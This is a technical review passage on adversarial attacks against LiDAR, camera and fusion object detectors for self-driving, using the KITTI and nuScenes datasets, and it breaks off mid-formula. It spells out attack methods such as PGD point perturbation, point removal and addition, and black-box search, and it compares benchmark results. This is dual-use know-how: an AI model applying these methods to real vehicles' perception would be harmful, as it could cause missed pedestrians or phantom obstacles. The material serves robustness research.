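# Adversarial vulnerability of object detectors on the KITTI and nuScenes driving datasets

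## The datasets, the detectors and the attacks

An object detector takes sensor data and returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score. Self-driving vehicles depend on detectors to find other road users, and nearly all current detectors are neural networks. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually within a set limit, to make the network give a wrong output. It can cause a detector to miss an object, misplace a box, assign the wrong class or report an object that isn't there. Researchers described the effect in image classifiers in 2013 and have since reproduced it in detectors that use camera images and in detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points.

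Few academic groups own a self-driving car, so most train and attack detectors on public recordings. KITTI and nuScenes are two of the most commonly used. Shared datasets make results easier to compare, but every result depends on the particular sensors, streets and scoring rules of its dataset.

### KITTI and nuScenes

*Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, 2012) presented KITTI as a set of benchmarks for object detection and other vision tasks. According to *Vision meets Robotics*, a companion paper on the raw data by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, the recordings come from a station wagon driven in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, on five days in September and October 2011, always in daylight. The car's LiDAR scanned a full circle, but annotators drew 3D boxes only around objects in view of the forward-facing reference camera, so a car behind the recording vehicle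 appears in the point cloud without a label.

The KITTI team chose images for the detection benchmark that had many unobstructed objects and a wide range of orientations, so the frames are not a random sample of driving. The team also kept each sequence entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Attack papers split the official training set again. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) follows earlier detection work in using 3,712 of the set's 7,481 frames for training and the other 3,769 for validation.

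nuScenes came from nuTonomy, a self-driving company that belongs to Aptiv. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, describe two electric cars with identical sensors that collected data in Boston and Singapore over six months. nuTonomy released a sample in September 2018 and the full set in March 2019. The team chose 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds by hand, with a preference for busy junctions, rare classes and dangerous situations, and labelled two frames per second all around the car. Rain accounts for 19.4% of the labelled frames and night for 11.6%; KITTI has neither. The official division gives 700 scenes to training, 150 to validation and 150 to testing.

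| | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 4 facing forward (2 colour, 2 greyscale) | 6 covering the full circle |
| LiDAR | 64 beams, 10 scans per second | 32 beams, 20 scans per second |
| LiDAR range | 120 m | up to 70 m |
| Vertical view of the LiDAR | 26.8° | 40° |
| Labelled area | front camera's view | full circle |
| Annotated frames | 7,481 for training, 7,518 for testing | about 40,000 in all |
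| Classes labelled | 8 | 23 |
| Classes in the detection task | car, pedestrian, cyclist | 10 |
| Usual data for attacks | 3,769 validation frames | 150 validation scenes |

A dataset's size matters as well as its content. In 2019, Caesar and colleagues trained detectors on varying amounts of nuScenes data. A LiDAR detector and a simple camera detector scored about the same when trained on as much data as KITTI contains, and the LiDAR detector scored higher only when trained on more. Rankings of detectors on KITTI may therefore partly reflect the dataset's small size.

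Attack studies use validation data because the test labels are secret. KITTI's organisers withhold them and score submissions on a server, as Geiger and colleagues announced at the launch, and nuScenes also runs a server. The usual attack measures the detector's error against the true boxes, so it needs labels. A researcher could build an attack without labels, run the detector on the altered test images and submit the output, but KITTI's server accepts only work with significant novelty that leads to a peer-reviewed paper, according to the benchmark's own page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. Anyone with a minor modification of an existing algorithm must evaluate it on a split of the training set. A drawback of using validation data is that developers often choose a detector's settings on the same frames, which can inflate its measured accuracy on clean data.

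### The detector families

LiDAR detectors differ mainly in how they turn an irregular point cloud into a form a network can process. Point-based detectors work on the coordinates directly. PointRCNN computes features for individual points and proposes boxes from the points it classifies as foreground. 3DSSD first thins the cloud with a sampling rule that favours points on objects.

Voxel-based detectors such as SECOND and Voxel R-CNN divide space into small boxes, or voxels, and usually describe each voxel by the mean of the points inside it. They then run a 3D convolution over the occupied voxels. In SECOND's standard configuration on KITTI, a voxel measures 5 by 5 by 10 cm. PointPillars, the best-known pillar-based detector, divides space into vertical columns instead. These form a flat grid, so it can use 2D convolutions, which take less computation than 3D ones. Zhang and colleagues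 count PointPillars as voxel-based, but *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats pillar-based models as a separate group. Some detectors, such as PV-RCNN, combine features from voxels with features from points.

The number of scans a detector uses also depends on the dataset. KITTI detectors normally work from a single scan. The nuScenes rules allow half a second of earlier data, or ten LiDAR sweeps. In the 2019 baseline tests, PointPillars scored 21.9% mAP, a standard accuracy measure, with one sweep and 28.8% with ten. An attacker who alters only the newest sweep therefore leaves most of a nuScenes detector's input unchanged.

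Monocular camera detectors estimate 3D boxes from one image. An image contains no explicit depth, so these detectors usually rely on assumptions about the scene, the camera or the objects, such as that cars cannot fly, according to Simonelli and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection*, introduces the detector MonoDIS. Bird's-eye-view (BEV) detectors first convert image features into a map of the ground. Simonelli and colleagues describe an early example, OFT, which projects image features into a 3D grid and then sums them along the vertical axis to produce the map. Later models such as BEVFormer build one map from all the cameras together.

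Fusion detectors use both camera and LiDAR data. CLOCs, published in 2020, runs an image detector and a LiDAR detector separately and combines their candidate boxes. LoGoNet, from 2023, merges the two kinds of data earlier, as features inside the network. A second sensor can in principle help the detector recover when someone tampers with the first, but it also gives the attacker another input to attack.

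### How an attack works

Write X for the input, G for the true boxes and L for the detection loss, the number that training tries to make small. It grows when the detector assigns wrong classes or draws boxes badly. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the loss as large as possible without exceeding the perturbation budget ε:

maximise L(X + δ, G) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The altered input X + δ is the adversarial example. ‖δ‖ is usually the largest change to any pixel value for images, and usually the longest distance any point moves for LiDAR. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) states the same aim as minimising the negative detection loss. Zhang and colleagues also state it this way, but add a penalty on the overall size of the change.

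No formula gives the best δ for a neural network, so attackers approach it in small steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Without the penalty term, one step on a point cloud takes the form:

Xₜ₊₁ = Clip( Xₜ + α · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖ ), where gₜ is the gradient of L with respect to Xₜ

The attacker runs the detector on the current input Xₜ, computes the loss and uses backpropagation to find the gradient gₜ, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each coordinate of each point increased. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights and reduce the loss, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase it. To do this, the attacker scales the gradient to length one, multiplies it by a step size α and adds the result to the coordinates. Clipping then keeps each point within the budget, a distance ε from its original position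 p. If a point has moved to a position q more than ε from p, the attacker moves it back along the straight line between them to p + ε(q − p)/‖q − p‖.

The cycle then repeats from the new input. PGD starts at a random point within the perturbation budget, which helps it avoid poor starting points, whereas the older iterative fast gradient method starts at the clean input. On images, attackers commonly replace the scaled gradient with its sign, so each pixel value goes up or down by α before clipping.

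Zhang and colleagues used 40 steps of size ε/30, with budgets from 0.5 to 10 cm. Without clipping, 40 steps at the 10 cm budget could move a point up to 13.3 cm, so the clipping sets the limit. The smallest budgets are within the 2 cm accuracy that the makers of both datasets give for their LiDAR. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst δ, so a detector that withstands it may still fail against a better attack.

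The procedure is more complicated for voxel-based detectors, which average the points in each voxel. All the points in a voxel therefore receive the same gradient, so the attacker cannot push them in different directions. A point may also cross into a neighbouring voxel when it moves, and the gradient does not capture this change.

Attackers can delete or add LiDAR points as well as move them. In a detachment attack, the attacker ranks points by the size of their gradient, deletes the highest-ranked ones and repeats the process on the remaining points. Zhang and colleagues removed at most 2% of the points over ten rounds. In an attachment attack, the attacker places new points where the gradient is largest and then shifts them by gradient steps; the same study added 164 points to each KITTI scan. A budget for these attacks has to limit the number of points deleted or added as well as any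 distance they move, so using the same ε does not make detachment and perturbation results comparable.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has the target model's parameters and gradients and can run PGD on it directly. This is the easiest position to attack from, so researchers use it to look for the worst case. A black-box attacker has neither. Some black-box attacks send many inputs to the target and use its outputs to guide the next attempt. Others rely on transfer, where the attacker makes an adversarial example on their own model and tries it on the target, in the hope that the two share weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues also test transfer between tasks and between datasets. The white-box attacks in these studies often also require the true boxes G, which nobody on a real road would have, although an attacker can substitute the detector's own output on the clean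 input.

Goals differ too. An untargeted attack of the kind above only requires that the output be wrong. More specific attacks aim at one of four errors, and each leaves a different trace in the scores:

- Hiding an object removes its box or pushes its confidence below the threshold, which produces a false negative.
- Misplacing shifts, turns or resizes the box. If the box no longer matches the object, the detector incurs a false negative and a false positive at once.
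- Misclassifying keeps the box but changes the class, so the error counts as a miss for the true class and a false alarm for the other.
- Inventing an object creates a false positive in empty space.

A single accuracy figure combines false positives, which can make a vehicle brake for a car that does not exist, with false negatives, which can make it fail to brake for a pedestrian. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis* therefore also reports the change in each separately.

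### Metrics

KITTI and nuScenes use different rules to decide which detections count as correct. KITTI uses intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the total area or volume they cover. Under the current rules on the benchmark page, a car detection needs an IoU of at least 0.7, and a pedestrian or cyclist detection at least 0.5. (The 2012 paper required more than 0.5 for every class.) KITTI's original detection benchmark compares flat boxes in the image, while its 3D benchmark, according to cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation*, compares boxes in space. nuScenes instead matches a detection to an object if their centres lie within a set distance of each other on the ground plane, and the scoring repeats this test at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule partly because a small position error on a pedestrian or bicycle can reduce the IoU to zero.

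If an attack shifts the predicted box of a 4 m long car forward by 0.8 m and changes nothing else, the predicted and ground-truth boxes share 3.2 m out of a combined 4.8 m. Their IoU is 0.67, which is a miss on KITTI. On nuScenes, the same prediction is a miss at the 0.5 m distance threshold but a match at the other three, so the attack appears milder there.

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. Average precision (AP) summarises the balance between them for one class as the detector's confidence threshold varies, and mAP is the mean of AP over classes. KITTI averages the precision at 40 recall levels. It used 11 until October 2019, so older figures are hard to compare with newer ones. KITTI also sorts objects into easy, moderate and hard by their height in the image, occlusion and truncation, and ranks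 detectors on the moderate set. nuScenes takes the area under the precision-recall curve, leaves out the part where precision or recall is below 10%, and averages over the four distances as well as the ten classes.

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds the quality of the matched boxes:

NDS = (1/10) · [ 5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, e)) ]

The sum runs over five average errors e on detections within 2 m of an object: position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing). In 2019 results, PointPillars and MonoDIS had almost the same mAP on the test set, 30.5% and 30.4%, but PointPillars scored 45.3% on NDS and MonoDIS 38.4%. MonoDIS had larger position errors, and its velocity error of 1.55 m/s exceeded the cap of 1, so the velocity term added nothing to its score. An attack that made its velocity estimates worse would not lower that term further.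 Both models were well behind the best entry of that year, which reached 52.8% mAP.

Many attack studies compare detectors with different initial accuracy using the mAP ratio, which *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) defines as mAP under attack divided by mAP on clean data, times 100. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis* instead uses the relative drop in AP, which is the share of clean AP lost under attack. Ratios can mislead on their own. A detector that falls from 80% to 44% mAP has a ratio of 55, and one that falls from 50% to 35% has a ratio of 70, yet the first still has the higher mAP under attack. LiDAR studies often also report the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, to indicate how visible the change is.

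Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that succeed, but studies can define attempts and success differently. One study may count each car as an attempt and its disappearance from the detector's output as a success, while another may count whole frames or require the car to stay hidden over several frames. Including cars that the detector missed before the attack also inflates the rate. Two success rates are comparable only if the studies make the same choices on all of these points.

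### Adversarial examples and natural corruptions

Fog, snow, dust and sensor noise also degrade detectors, without any attacker. The nuScenes recordings include some of these conditions. In 2019 Caesar and colleagues found that mAP was lower on night scenes than on the full validation set, with a relative drop of 36% for PointPillars, 55% for OFT and 58% for MonoDIS. Newer detectors may not show the same losses, and the figures are less certain because the night scenes contain few objects.

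KITTI has no bad weather, so researchers simulate it. Zhang and colleagues applied five corruptions: snow, missing laser beams, the loss of half the points on each object, random jitter, and crosstalk, in which one LiDAR picks up pulses from another. They argue that adversarial examples are plausible even without an attacker, because range errors shift points, dark surfaces and fog remove them, and crosstalk adds them. This argument is fair for the size of the changes but not for their pattern. Their jitter has a standard deviation of 6 cm along each axis, which moves a point nearly 10 cm on average, about as far as their largest perturbation budget allows. But jitter moves neighbouring points in unrelated directions, while PGD moves them together in whatever way raises the loss. A detector can therefore perform well under noise and still fail under an attack of the same size, and its score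 under PGD does not predict its performance in fog.

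## White-box and black-box attacks on LiDAR detectors

Most of the evidence on how LiDAR detectors respond to adversarial examples on KITTI and nuScenes comes from two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues attacked eight detectors on KITTI in a study posted in 2022 and revised in 2023. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues attacked four on nuScenes in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis* (July 2026). Both teams found that small changes to a point cloud can remove most of a detector's accuracy, but they disagree about which designs are at risk. PointPillars, the only detector in both benchmarks, was the most fragile of the eight when Zhang's team moved points but the least fragile of the four when Chandorkar's team did.

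### Eight detectors on KITTI

Zhang and colleagues chose four voxel-based detectors and two point-based ones, plus PointPillars and PV-RCNN. They used published weights where these existed and trained the rest with the developers' default settings.

The table gives mAP ratios for the three white-box attacks, in which the attacker could move every point by up to 10 cm, delete 2% of the points, or add 164 points and move each of them by up to 30 cm. The last column gives a black-box result, explained below in the discussion of transfer.

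| Detector | Type | Clean mAP (%) | Points moved | Points removed | Points added | Points moved, attack made on a segmentation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | voxel | 69.64 | 70.80 | 67.92 | 85.50 | 48.09 |
| Voxel R-CNN | voxel | 74.36 | 80.24 | 64.84 | 91.45 | 59.95 |
| PDV | voxel | 75.91 | 61.61 | 48.13 | 64.14 | 61.72 |
| Part-A² | voxel | 74.85 | 75.11 | 64.54 | 92.58 | 47.43 |
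| PointPillars | pillar | 67.22 | 7.28 | 65.14 | 89.80 | 80.23 |
| PV-RCNN | voxel and point | 71.03 | 49.80 | 63.21 | 90.56 | 43.20 |
| 3DSSD | point | 71.48 | 19.07 | 57.75 | 68.27 | 62.15 |
| PointRCNN | point | 72.62 | 14.44 | 68.49 | 72.86 | 56.88 |
| Average | | 72.14 | 47.29 | 62.50 | 81.89 | 57.46 |

Moving points did the most damage on average and produced the largest differences between detectors. PointPillars fell from 67.22% to 4.90% mAP, while Voxel R-CNN still reached 59.67%. (The paper's running text says PointPillars kept 72.82% of its clean mAP, a misprint for 7.28%.) These differences appeared only as points were allowed to move farther. With a limit of 0.5 cm, every detector kept at least 90% of its clean mAP. At 3 cm, slightly above the LiDAR's 2 cm accuracy, PointPillars lost almost half. Repeated small steps also did more damage than a single large gradient step. Detectors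 kept an average of 47.29% of their clean mAP after the 40 steps of PGD, compared with 70.01% after the single step.

The detectors differed less when the attacker removed points. PDV was the most vulnerable to both removed and added points. It uses the number of points inside each candidate box to adjust its confidence, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this makes it sensitive to any attack that changes the count.

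A larger budget did not always make attachment more effective. SECOND's mAP fell to 53.59% when the added points could move 50 cm, but rose to 60.40% when they could move 1 m. In 2026, *LiDAR-SHIELD* reported a similar rise with 300 added points. Both papers suggest that with a large budget, the new points move away from the places where they have the most influence. But an attacker with a 1 m budget can still move points only 50 cm, so the strongest possible attack cannot get weaker as the budget grows. The rise therefore shows that the search missed better attacks, and the attachment figures probably understate the danger.

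Neither accuracy on clean data nor model size predicted robustness. PDV was the most accurate detector on clean data but lost more accuracy than SECOND under all three attacks. SECOND and PointRCNN are similar in size, with 5.3 and 4.0 million parameters, but when the attacker moved points, SECOND kept 70.80% of its mAP and PointRCNN kept only 14.44%.

*LiDAR-SHIELD* repeated the perturbation test on two of the eight detectors with the same number and size of steps. At 10 cm, SECOND kept 65.48% and PointPillars 10.59%, both close to the earlier figures. No later work seems to have tested the other six detectors with these settings.

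### Why gradients work poorly on voxels

The high scores of the voxel-based detectors owe something to a weakness in the attack. Because most of them describe a voxel by the mean f of its N points, the loss L has the same gradient for every point pᵢ in it:

∂L/∂pᵢ = (1/N) · ∂L/∂f

Zhang and colleagues consider this a handicap for the attacker. It matters only once points start to cross into neighbouring voxels, because the attacker cannot move one point across the boundary while keeping another inside. Until then, the network receives only the mean of the points in each voxel, so moving them separately would give the attacker no advantage.

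Those crossings also cause a problem because a sparse 3D convolution uses the positions of the occupied voxels as well as the values in them. After moving the points, the attacker can keep their old voxel assignments or assign them to voxels again (re-voxelisation). Zhang and colleagues tried both on SECOND with PGD. With the old assignments, the pattern of occupied voxels never changes and the detector still recognises most shapes, so SECOND kept 98.63% of its mAP at 10 cm. Re-voxelisation gives the detector a realistic input, but the attacker computed the gradient for the old grid. SECOND then kept 93.77% at 10 cm, and at 7 cm its mAP was 103.19% of the clean value.

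The team then kept the re-voxelisation but reversed the sign of each step, so that points moved in the direction that should have lowered the loss. SECOND's ratio fell to 70.80%, the figure in the table. The reversal still helped the attacker with voxels of 10 by 10 by 20 cm, but with voxels of 20 by 20 by 40 cm the ratio was 89.55% for the ordinary direction and 101.78% for the reversed one. Fewer points leave a large voxel, which may be why following the ordinary gradient works better there. The team kept the detectors' default voxel sizes and used re-voxelisation and reversed steps in their later tests.

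An attack that works better when it steps against its own gradient is unlikely to be close to the worst case, so SECOND's 70.80% is best read as an upper limit on what the detector would keep under a stronger attack with the same budget. It is also unclear how general the reversal is. *LiDAR-SHIELD* describes ordinary PGD with no reversed step, yet its attack reduced SECOND to 65.48%, so the effect could come from one implementation rather than from voxels themselves.

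### The pillar encoding

PointPillars has taller cells than the voxel-based detectors, uses no 3D convolutions, and describes each point differently. These differences could explain its collapse. Zhang and colleagues first trained versions with pillars between 8 and 20 cm wide. None kept more than 8% of its mAP at the 10 cm budget.

They then changed how PointPillars describes each point. It normally records the point's absolute coordinates, its intensity (the strength of the returned laser pulse), and its offsets from the mean of the points in the pillar and from the pillar's centre. The ratio was 7.28% with both offsets, 11.59% with only the offset from the centre, and 25.24% with only the offset from the mean. Without either offset, it rose to 64.25%, similar to several voxel-based detectors. That version still had no 3D convolutions, so their absence cannot be the main cause of the low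 ratio.

Scale may explain this. A shift of 10 cm is small relative to a coordinate that ranges over tens of metres, but it equals the largest horizontal offset that a point can normally have, along one axis, from the centre of a pillar 20 cm wide. The offsets therefore magnify the changes that an attacker can make. The paper reports only ratios for these versions, so it does not show how much removing the offsets reduces clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tested them only with gradients from the same model. Removing the offsets may have made those gradients less useful to the attacker without making the detector equally hard to fool by other means.

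### What transfer shows about white-box scores

Researchers can check the quality of a white-box attack by comparing it with a transfer attack, which is developed on a different model. The transfer attacker knows less about the target, so a well-designed white-box attack should do at least as much damage.

On KITTI, white-box attacks often did less damage than perturbations made on another model. Perturbations made on PointRCNN reduced SECOND to 49.77% of its mAP, Voxel R-CNN to 58.47% and Part-A² to 52.59%, each more than 20 points lower than under the detector's own white-box attack. Zhang and colleagues also made perturbations on PointNet++, a point-based network they trained for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to each point without drawing boxes. These left SECOND with 48.09% of its mAP, compared with 70.80% under its own white-box attack. With MI-FGM, an iterative gradient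 method that adds momentum to the steps, the figure was 41.92%.

The likely reason is that PointRCNN and PointNet++ read the points directly. An attacker can use their gradients to move each point separately, and the resulting pattern survives re-voxelisation better than one computed through voxel averages. Zhang and colleagues warn that high white-box scores do not make voxel-based detectors inherently robust, but still judge them more robust overall than the point-based ones. Their results support that ranking, but with a smaller gap than the white-box scores alone suggest. PointRCNN's lowest score in these tests was 14.44%, which is 56 points below SECOND's white-box result but only 27 below the 41.92% that SECOND kept under the segmentation attack.

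Point-deletion attacks transferred even more widely. Each of the other seven detectors lost more mAP when the attacker used PDV's gradients to choose which points to delete than when it used the detector's own. PointRCNN, for example, kept 43.85% instead of 68.49%. The white-box removal scores in the table therefore also overstate the robustness of most detectors.

PointPillars showed the opposite pattern. Attacks using its own gradients broke it easily, but it kept between 80.48% and 95.44% of its mAP under perturbations made on the other seven detectors. It was the least affected target regardless of which of the seven was the source. Perturbations made on PointPillars were also relatively weak against most other detectors.

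### Four detectors on nuScenes

Chandorkar and colleagues asked whether recent detectors resist attacks better than their predecessors. They chose an older and a newer pillar-based model, PointPillars and PillarNeSt, and an older and a newer voxel-based model, CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D. PillarNeSt adds a backbone that its developers first trained on images. CenterPoint detects objects as peaks in a heatmap of likely object centres. FocalFormer3D uses a transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the scene, to search again for objects it first missed. The team trained their own PointPillars model and used published weights for the other three. Clean mAP was 35.9% for PointPillars, 66.9% for PillarNeSt, 58.0% for CenterPoint and 70.5% for FocalFormer3D.

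Three of the five attacks are variants of IoU-S, a white-box method that lowers a detector's confidence instead of raising its whole training loss. It defines the confidence of a detection as:

confidence = √(P × S)

where P is the predicted class probability and S is a score for how well the box overlaps the object. The variants move, add or remove points. A fourth attack, also white-box, works on the network's internal features: it suppresses those that contribute most to detection and strengthens those that contribute least. The fifth is black-box and comes from *LiDAttack* (2024), which appeared in a journal in 2025.

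The table shows the results for cars. The first number in each cell is the relative drop in AP and the second is the relative drop in average confidence, both in per cent. A negative number means an improvement.

| Detector | Points moved | Points added | Points removed | Features altered | LiDAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 10.0 / 18.7 | 85.4 / 42.2 | 25.9 / 5.9 | 8.6 / 19.3 | 0.0 / −0.1 |
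| PillarNeSt | 20.2 / 6.4 | 32.2 / 4.6 | 24.6 / 1.3 | 8.0 / 12.6 | 0.0 / −0.2 |
| CenterPoint | 65.5 / 41.8 | 3.9 / 6.2 | 15.1 / 2.5 | 16.6 / 25.7 | −0.1 / −0.3 |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9 / 59.2 | 7.8 / 17.7 | 20.6 / 2.5 | 17.5 / 37.1 | 0.3 / −2.0 |

The paper gives the budgets only in an appendix and reports one result per attack, so its main results don't show how far the points moved or how the losses grow with the budget.

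The two voxel-based detectors lost the most AP when the attacker moved points, and the two pillar-based detectors lost the most when the attacker added them, as Chandorkar and colleagues had expected. They acknowledge that every attack favours some designs, and they selected the attacks so that each detector would face at least one suited to its weaknesses. This is reasonable for a stress test, but an average over these attacks would depend on which ones were chosen. They also expected removing points to be particularly hard on heatmap-based detectors such as CenterPoint, but it reduced CenterPoint's AP less than that of the other three detectors.

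According to the paper, recent models are as vulnerable as older ones, but its results for cars are more mixed. When the attacker moved points, FocalFormer3D lost less AP than CenterPoint, but PillarNeSt did worse than PointPillars. When the attacker added points, PillarNeSt lost much less AP than PointPillars. When the attacker removed points, the differences between old and new models were small.

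Removing points reduced the detectors' AP by 15% to 26% but their average confidence by no more than 6%, which suggests that the detectors missed some cars but kept high confidence in the ones they found. The team's error counts are consistent with this, as missed objects were the main problem across the attacks. When a detector still found an object, the attacks degraded its estimate of the object's orientation more than its estimates of size or position. A planner that relies on orientation could misjudge where a car is about to go.

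The team also calculated an attack success rate, counting an attack as successful if the detector misclassified the object or gave it a confidence below 0.15. They left out objects that the detector had missed on clean data. On average over the four detectors, the rate was 70% for the attack that moved points and between 48% and 50% for the other three white-box attacks. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.10 did not change the average.

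Distance had less influence than Chandorkar and colleagues expected. LiDAR returns more points from nearby objects, and these were harder to hide with most attacks. But the perturbation and feature attacks succeeded about equally often within 20 m, from 20 to 35 m and from 35 to 50 m. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) reports that between 5 and 26 m, cars were generally easier to attack the farther away they were. Most of that range lies inside Chandorkar and colleagues' nearest group, so both results can be right. The frustum attack manipulates points in selected wedges of the scene. It reduced recall for cars to below 0.6 in most tests on both detectors, at an IoU threshold of 0.7, the same threshold KITTI uses.

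### Are pillars fragile?

The KITTI and nuScenes results for PointPillars contradict each other on both attacks, moving points and adding them. On KITTI, moving points removed almost all of the detector's mean AP, while adding points removed only about 10%. On nuScenes, moving points removed 10.0% of its car AP and adding points removed 85.4%. The KITTI figures cover three classes and the nuScenes figures only cars, but this cannot explain the gap for moved points. The mean AP on KITTI after that attack was 4.90%, so the AP for cars was at most 14.7%, even if the other two classes scored zero.

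Differences between datasets probably do not explain the disagreement about moved points. Both teams also ran their attacks on Waymo, a third driving dataset, and each found much the same ranking there as on its main dataset, so they disagree even on shared data.

The budget could explain part of PointPillars' good result on nuScenes. With a limit of 0.5 cm on KITTI, PointPillars lost 9% of its mAP, close to its loss on nuScenes. But at that limit the four voxel-based detectors on KITTI lost about 2% at most, whereas CenterPoint lost 65.5% on nuScenes. A small budget would therefore explain the result only if CenterPoint were far more fragile than the older voxel-based models, and nobody has compared them under the same attack. Budget is a more likely explanation for attacks that add points, because the ranking on KITTI depends on it. PointPillars kept a larger share of its mAP than SECOND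 when added points could move 30 cm, but a smaller share at 1 m.

IoU-S targets detection confidence, while PGD raises the whole detection loss, which also displaces boxes and creates false ones. AP depends on how a detector ranks its detections, not on the confidence values themselves. If an attack reduced every confidence by the same proportion and none fell below the detector's cut-off, AP would stay the same. With IoU-S, PointPillars lost more confidence than AP when the attacker moved points on nuScenes. However, it lost 85.4% of its AP when the attacker added points, so an attack that targets confidence can still greatly reduce a pillar-based detector's AP.

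That leaves the implementation, where small choices have large effects. SECOND's score on KITTI ranged from 70.80% to 98.63% depending on re-voxelisation and the direction of the steps, and PointPillars' from 7.28% to 64.25% depending on the local offsets. The main text of the nuScenes study does not say how its perturbation attack handles any of these, or whether the attacks altered all the LiDAR sweeps that a nuScenes detector may combine or only the newest. The perturbation attack may have been poorly fitted, since the 10.0% loss is within the 5% to 20% that PointPillars lost on KITTI to perturbations made on other detectors. *LiDAR-SHIELD* supports the KITTI result, but it followed Zhang and colleagues' settings closely and is not a fully independent check.

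A successful attack is also stronger evidence than a failed one, because it proves that a damaging input exists within the budget. PointPillars is therefore fragile to moved points on KITTI and to added points on nuScenes, even though some results were mild. Chandorkar and colleagues claim more broadly that pillar-based detectors are more robust than voxel-based ones. That claim needs a stronger test, because it is based on two models of each kind and a perturbation attack that they expected to favour pillars.

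Such a test would take one PointPillars and one CenterPoint trained on nuScenes, keep their weights fixed, and attack both with PGD on the full loss and with IoU-S. Both attacks would use the same budgets, from 0.5 to 10 cm, and reassign the points to the grid after every step. If PointPillars collapsed under PGD but not under IoU-S, the attack objective would be the cause. If it collapsed under both, the original nuScenes result would come from its budget or its code, and the experimenters could run that code at the new budgets to find out which. If it survived both, they would need to repeat the comparison on KITTI with the same code, with and without the local offsets, to see whether the data or the version of PointPillars made the difference.

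### Attacks without gradients

*LiDAttack* needs only the detector's output. It searches for perturbations by combining a genetic algorithm with simulated annealing. The genetic algorithm runs the detector on a population of candidates (20 by default), keeps those that harm detection most, then mixes and randomly changes them to produce the next generation. Simulated annealing accepts worse candidates often at first and more rarely later, so that the search does not settle on a solution too early. The method also limits the distance between the altered points to make them less conspicuous.

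The black-box attack had almost no effect in Chandorkar and colleagues' nuScenes benchmark. The largest drop in car AP was 0.3%, and CenterPoint's AP rose slightly. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks. However, *LiDAR-SHIELD* used an attack based on the same method to reduce SECOND's mAP on KITTI from 70.43% to 52.51%, a relative drop of about 25%. It placed 20 points within 0.5 m of each target's box and allowed up to 1,000 queries per target. Zhang and colleagues' transfer attacks, also black-box, cut SECOND's mAP by more than half. The nuScenes result covers only one attack in one configuration, so it does not support a conclusion about black-box attacks in general.

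The original *LiDAttack* experiments report ASR for separate types of target object, with ten altered points as one of the settings, while the benchmark reports AP over all cars. An attack that picks one car in a scene of twenty and hides it every time has an ASR of 100% but lowers recall by only five percentage points. The original experiments may also have used more queries. Their settings allow 1,000 generations of 20 candidates, or up to 20,000 evaluations if the detector scores every candidate each time, which is far more than *LiDAR-SHIELD* permitted. A high ASR in the original experiments would therefore not contradict the small AP losses on nuScenes. Only a rerun with the same targets and the same numbers of altered points and queries could show whether the newer detectors are harder to attack.

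Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, used no optimisation. They argue that when a detector fails against an optimised attack, it's hard to tell whether the detector is weak or the attack is unusually strong. They instead tested simple changes, ordered by level. Level 0 is the unaltered data. At level 1 random points move in random directions, at level 2 random points move towards the centre, and at level 3 outer points move towards the centre. Level 4 adds or deletes points at random, and level 5 adds or deletes outer points. They also define a level 6 for optimised attacks but did not run it.

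They tested PointPillars, SECOND, PointRCNN, PV-RCNN, Part-A² and VoxSeT, a detector that processes voxels with a transformer. All six withstood level 1, but none was robust at level 2 or above. This is stronger evidence of weakness than a failure under PGD, because the attacker needs neither the detector's weights nor any queries to it, although the attacker must know which points belong to an object. They also judged the detectors' performance on unaltered data insufficient, so some of the errors at higher levels would have occurred without the attack.

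The order of the Hi-ALPS levels is based on the idea that outer points matter most because they define an object's outline. Chandorkar and colleagues tested a related idea on nuScenes and Waymo by splitting each object's points into inner and outer groups of about equal size. In the five most effective combinations of detector and attack, changes to the inner and outer groups usually succeeded about equally often. Hi-ALPS can still show that a detector fails under simple changes, but a higher level is not necessarily a harder test for every model.

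## Image perturbations against camera and fusion detectors

Image attacks avoid the problem that voxels cause in LiDAR attacks, because each pixel is a separate numerical input and attackers can use the gradient to work out how to change it. Small pixel changes can reduce the mAP of camera detectors on nuScenes to nearly zero. Fusion detectors usually keep more of their accuracy because the LiDAR data remain intact, but attacking only the images can still make some of them less accurate than a LiDAR-only detector.

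### Attacks on class and position

Xie, Li and colleagues (2023; journal version 2024) attacked monocular and multi-camera detectors on nuScenes in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*. The monocular detectors were FCOS3D and PGD-Det, which is unrelated to the PGD attack. Among the multi-camera detectors, BEVDet and BEVDepth estimate a depth for each part of the image and use it to place image features on a map of the ground. DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer do not estimate depth separately. They gather image features for each of a set of learned vectors called queries.

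The white-box attacks had two goals. To change an object's class, the attacker maximises the cross-entropy loss, which in its usual form is:

L_cls = −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of labelled objects and pᵢ is the probability that the detector gives to the true class of object i. To misplace the object, the attacker maximises the error in the predicted box:

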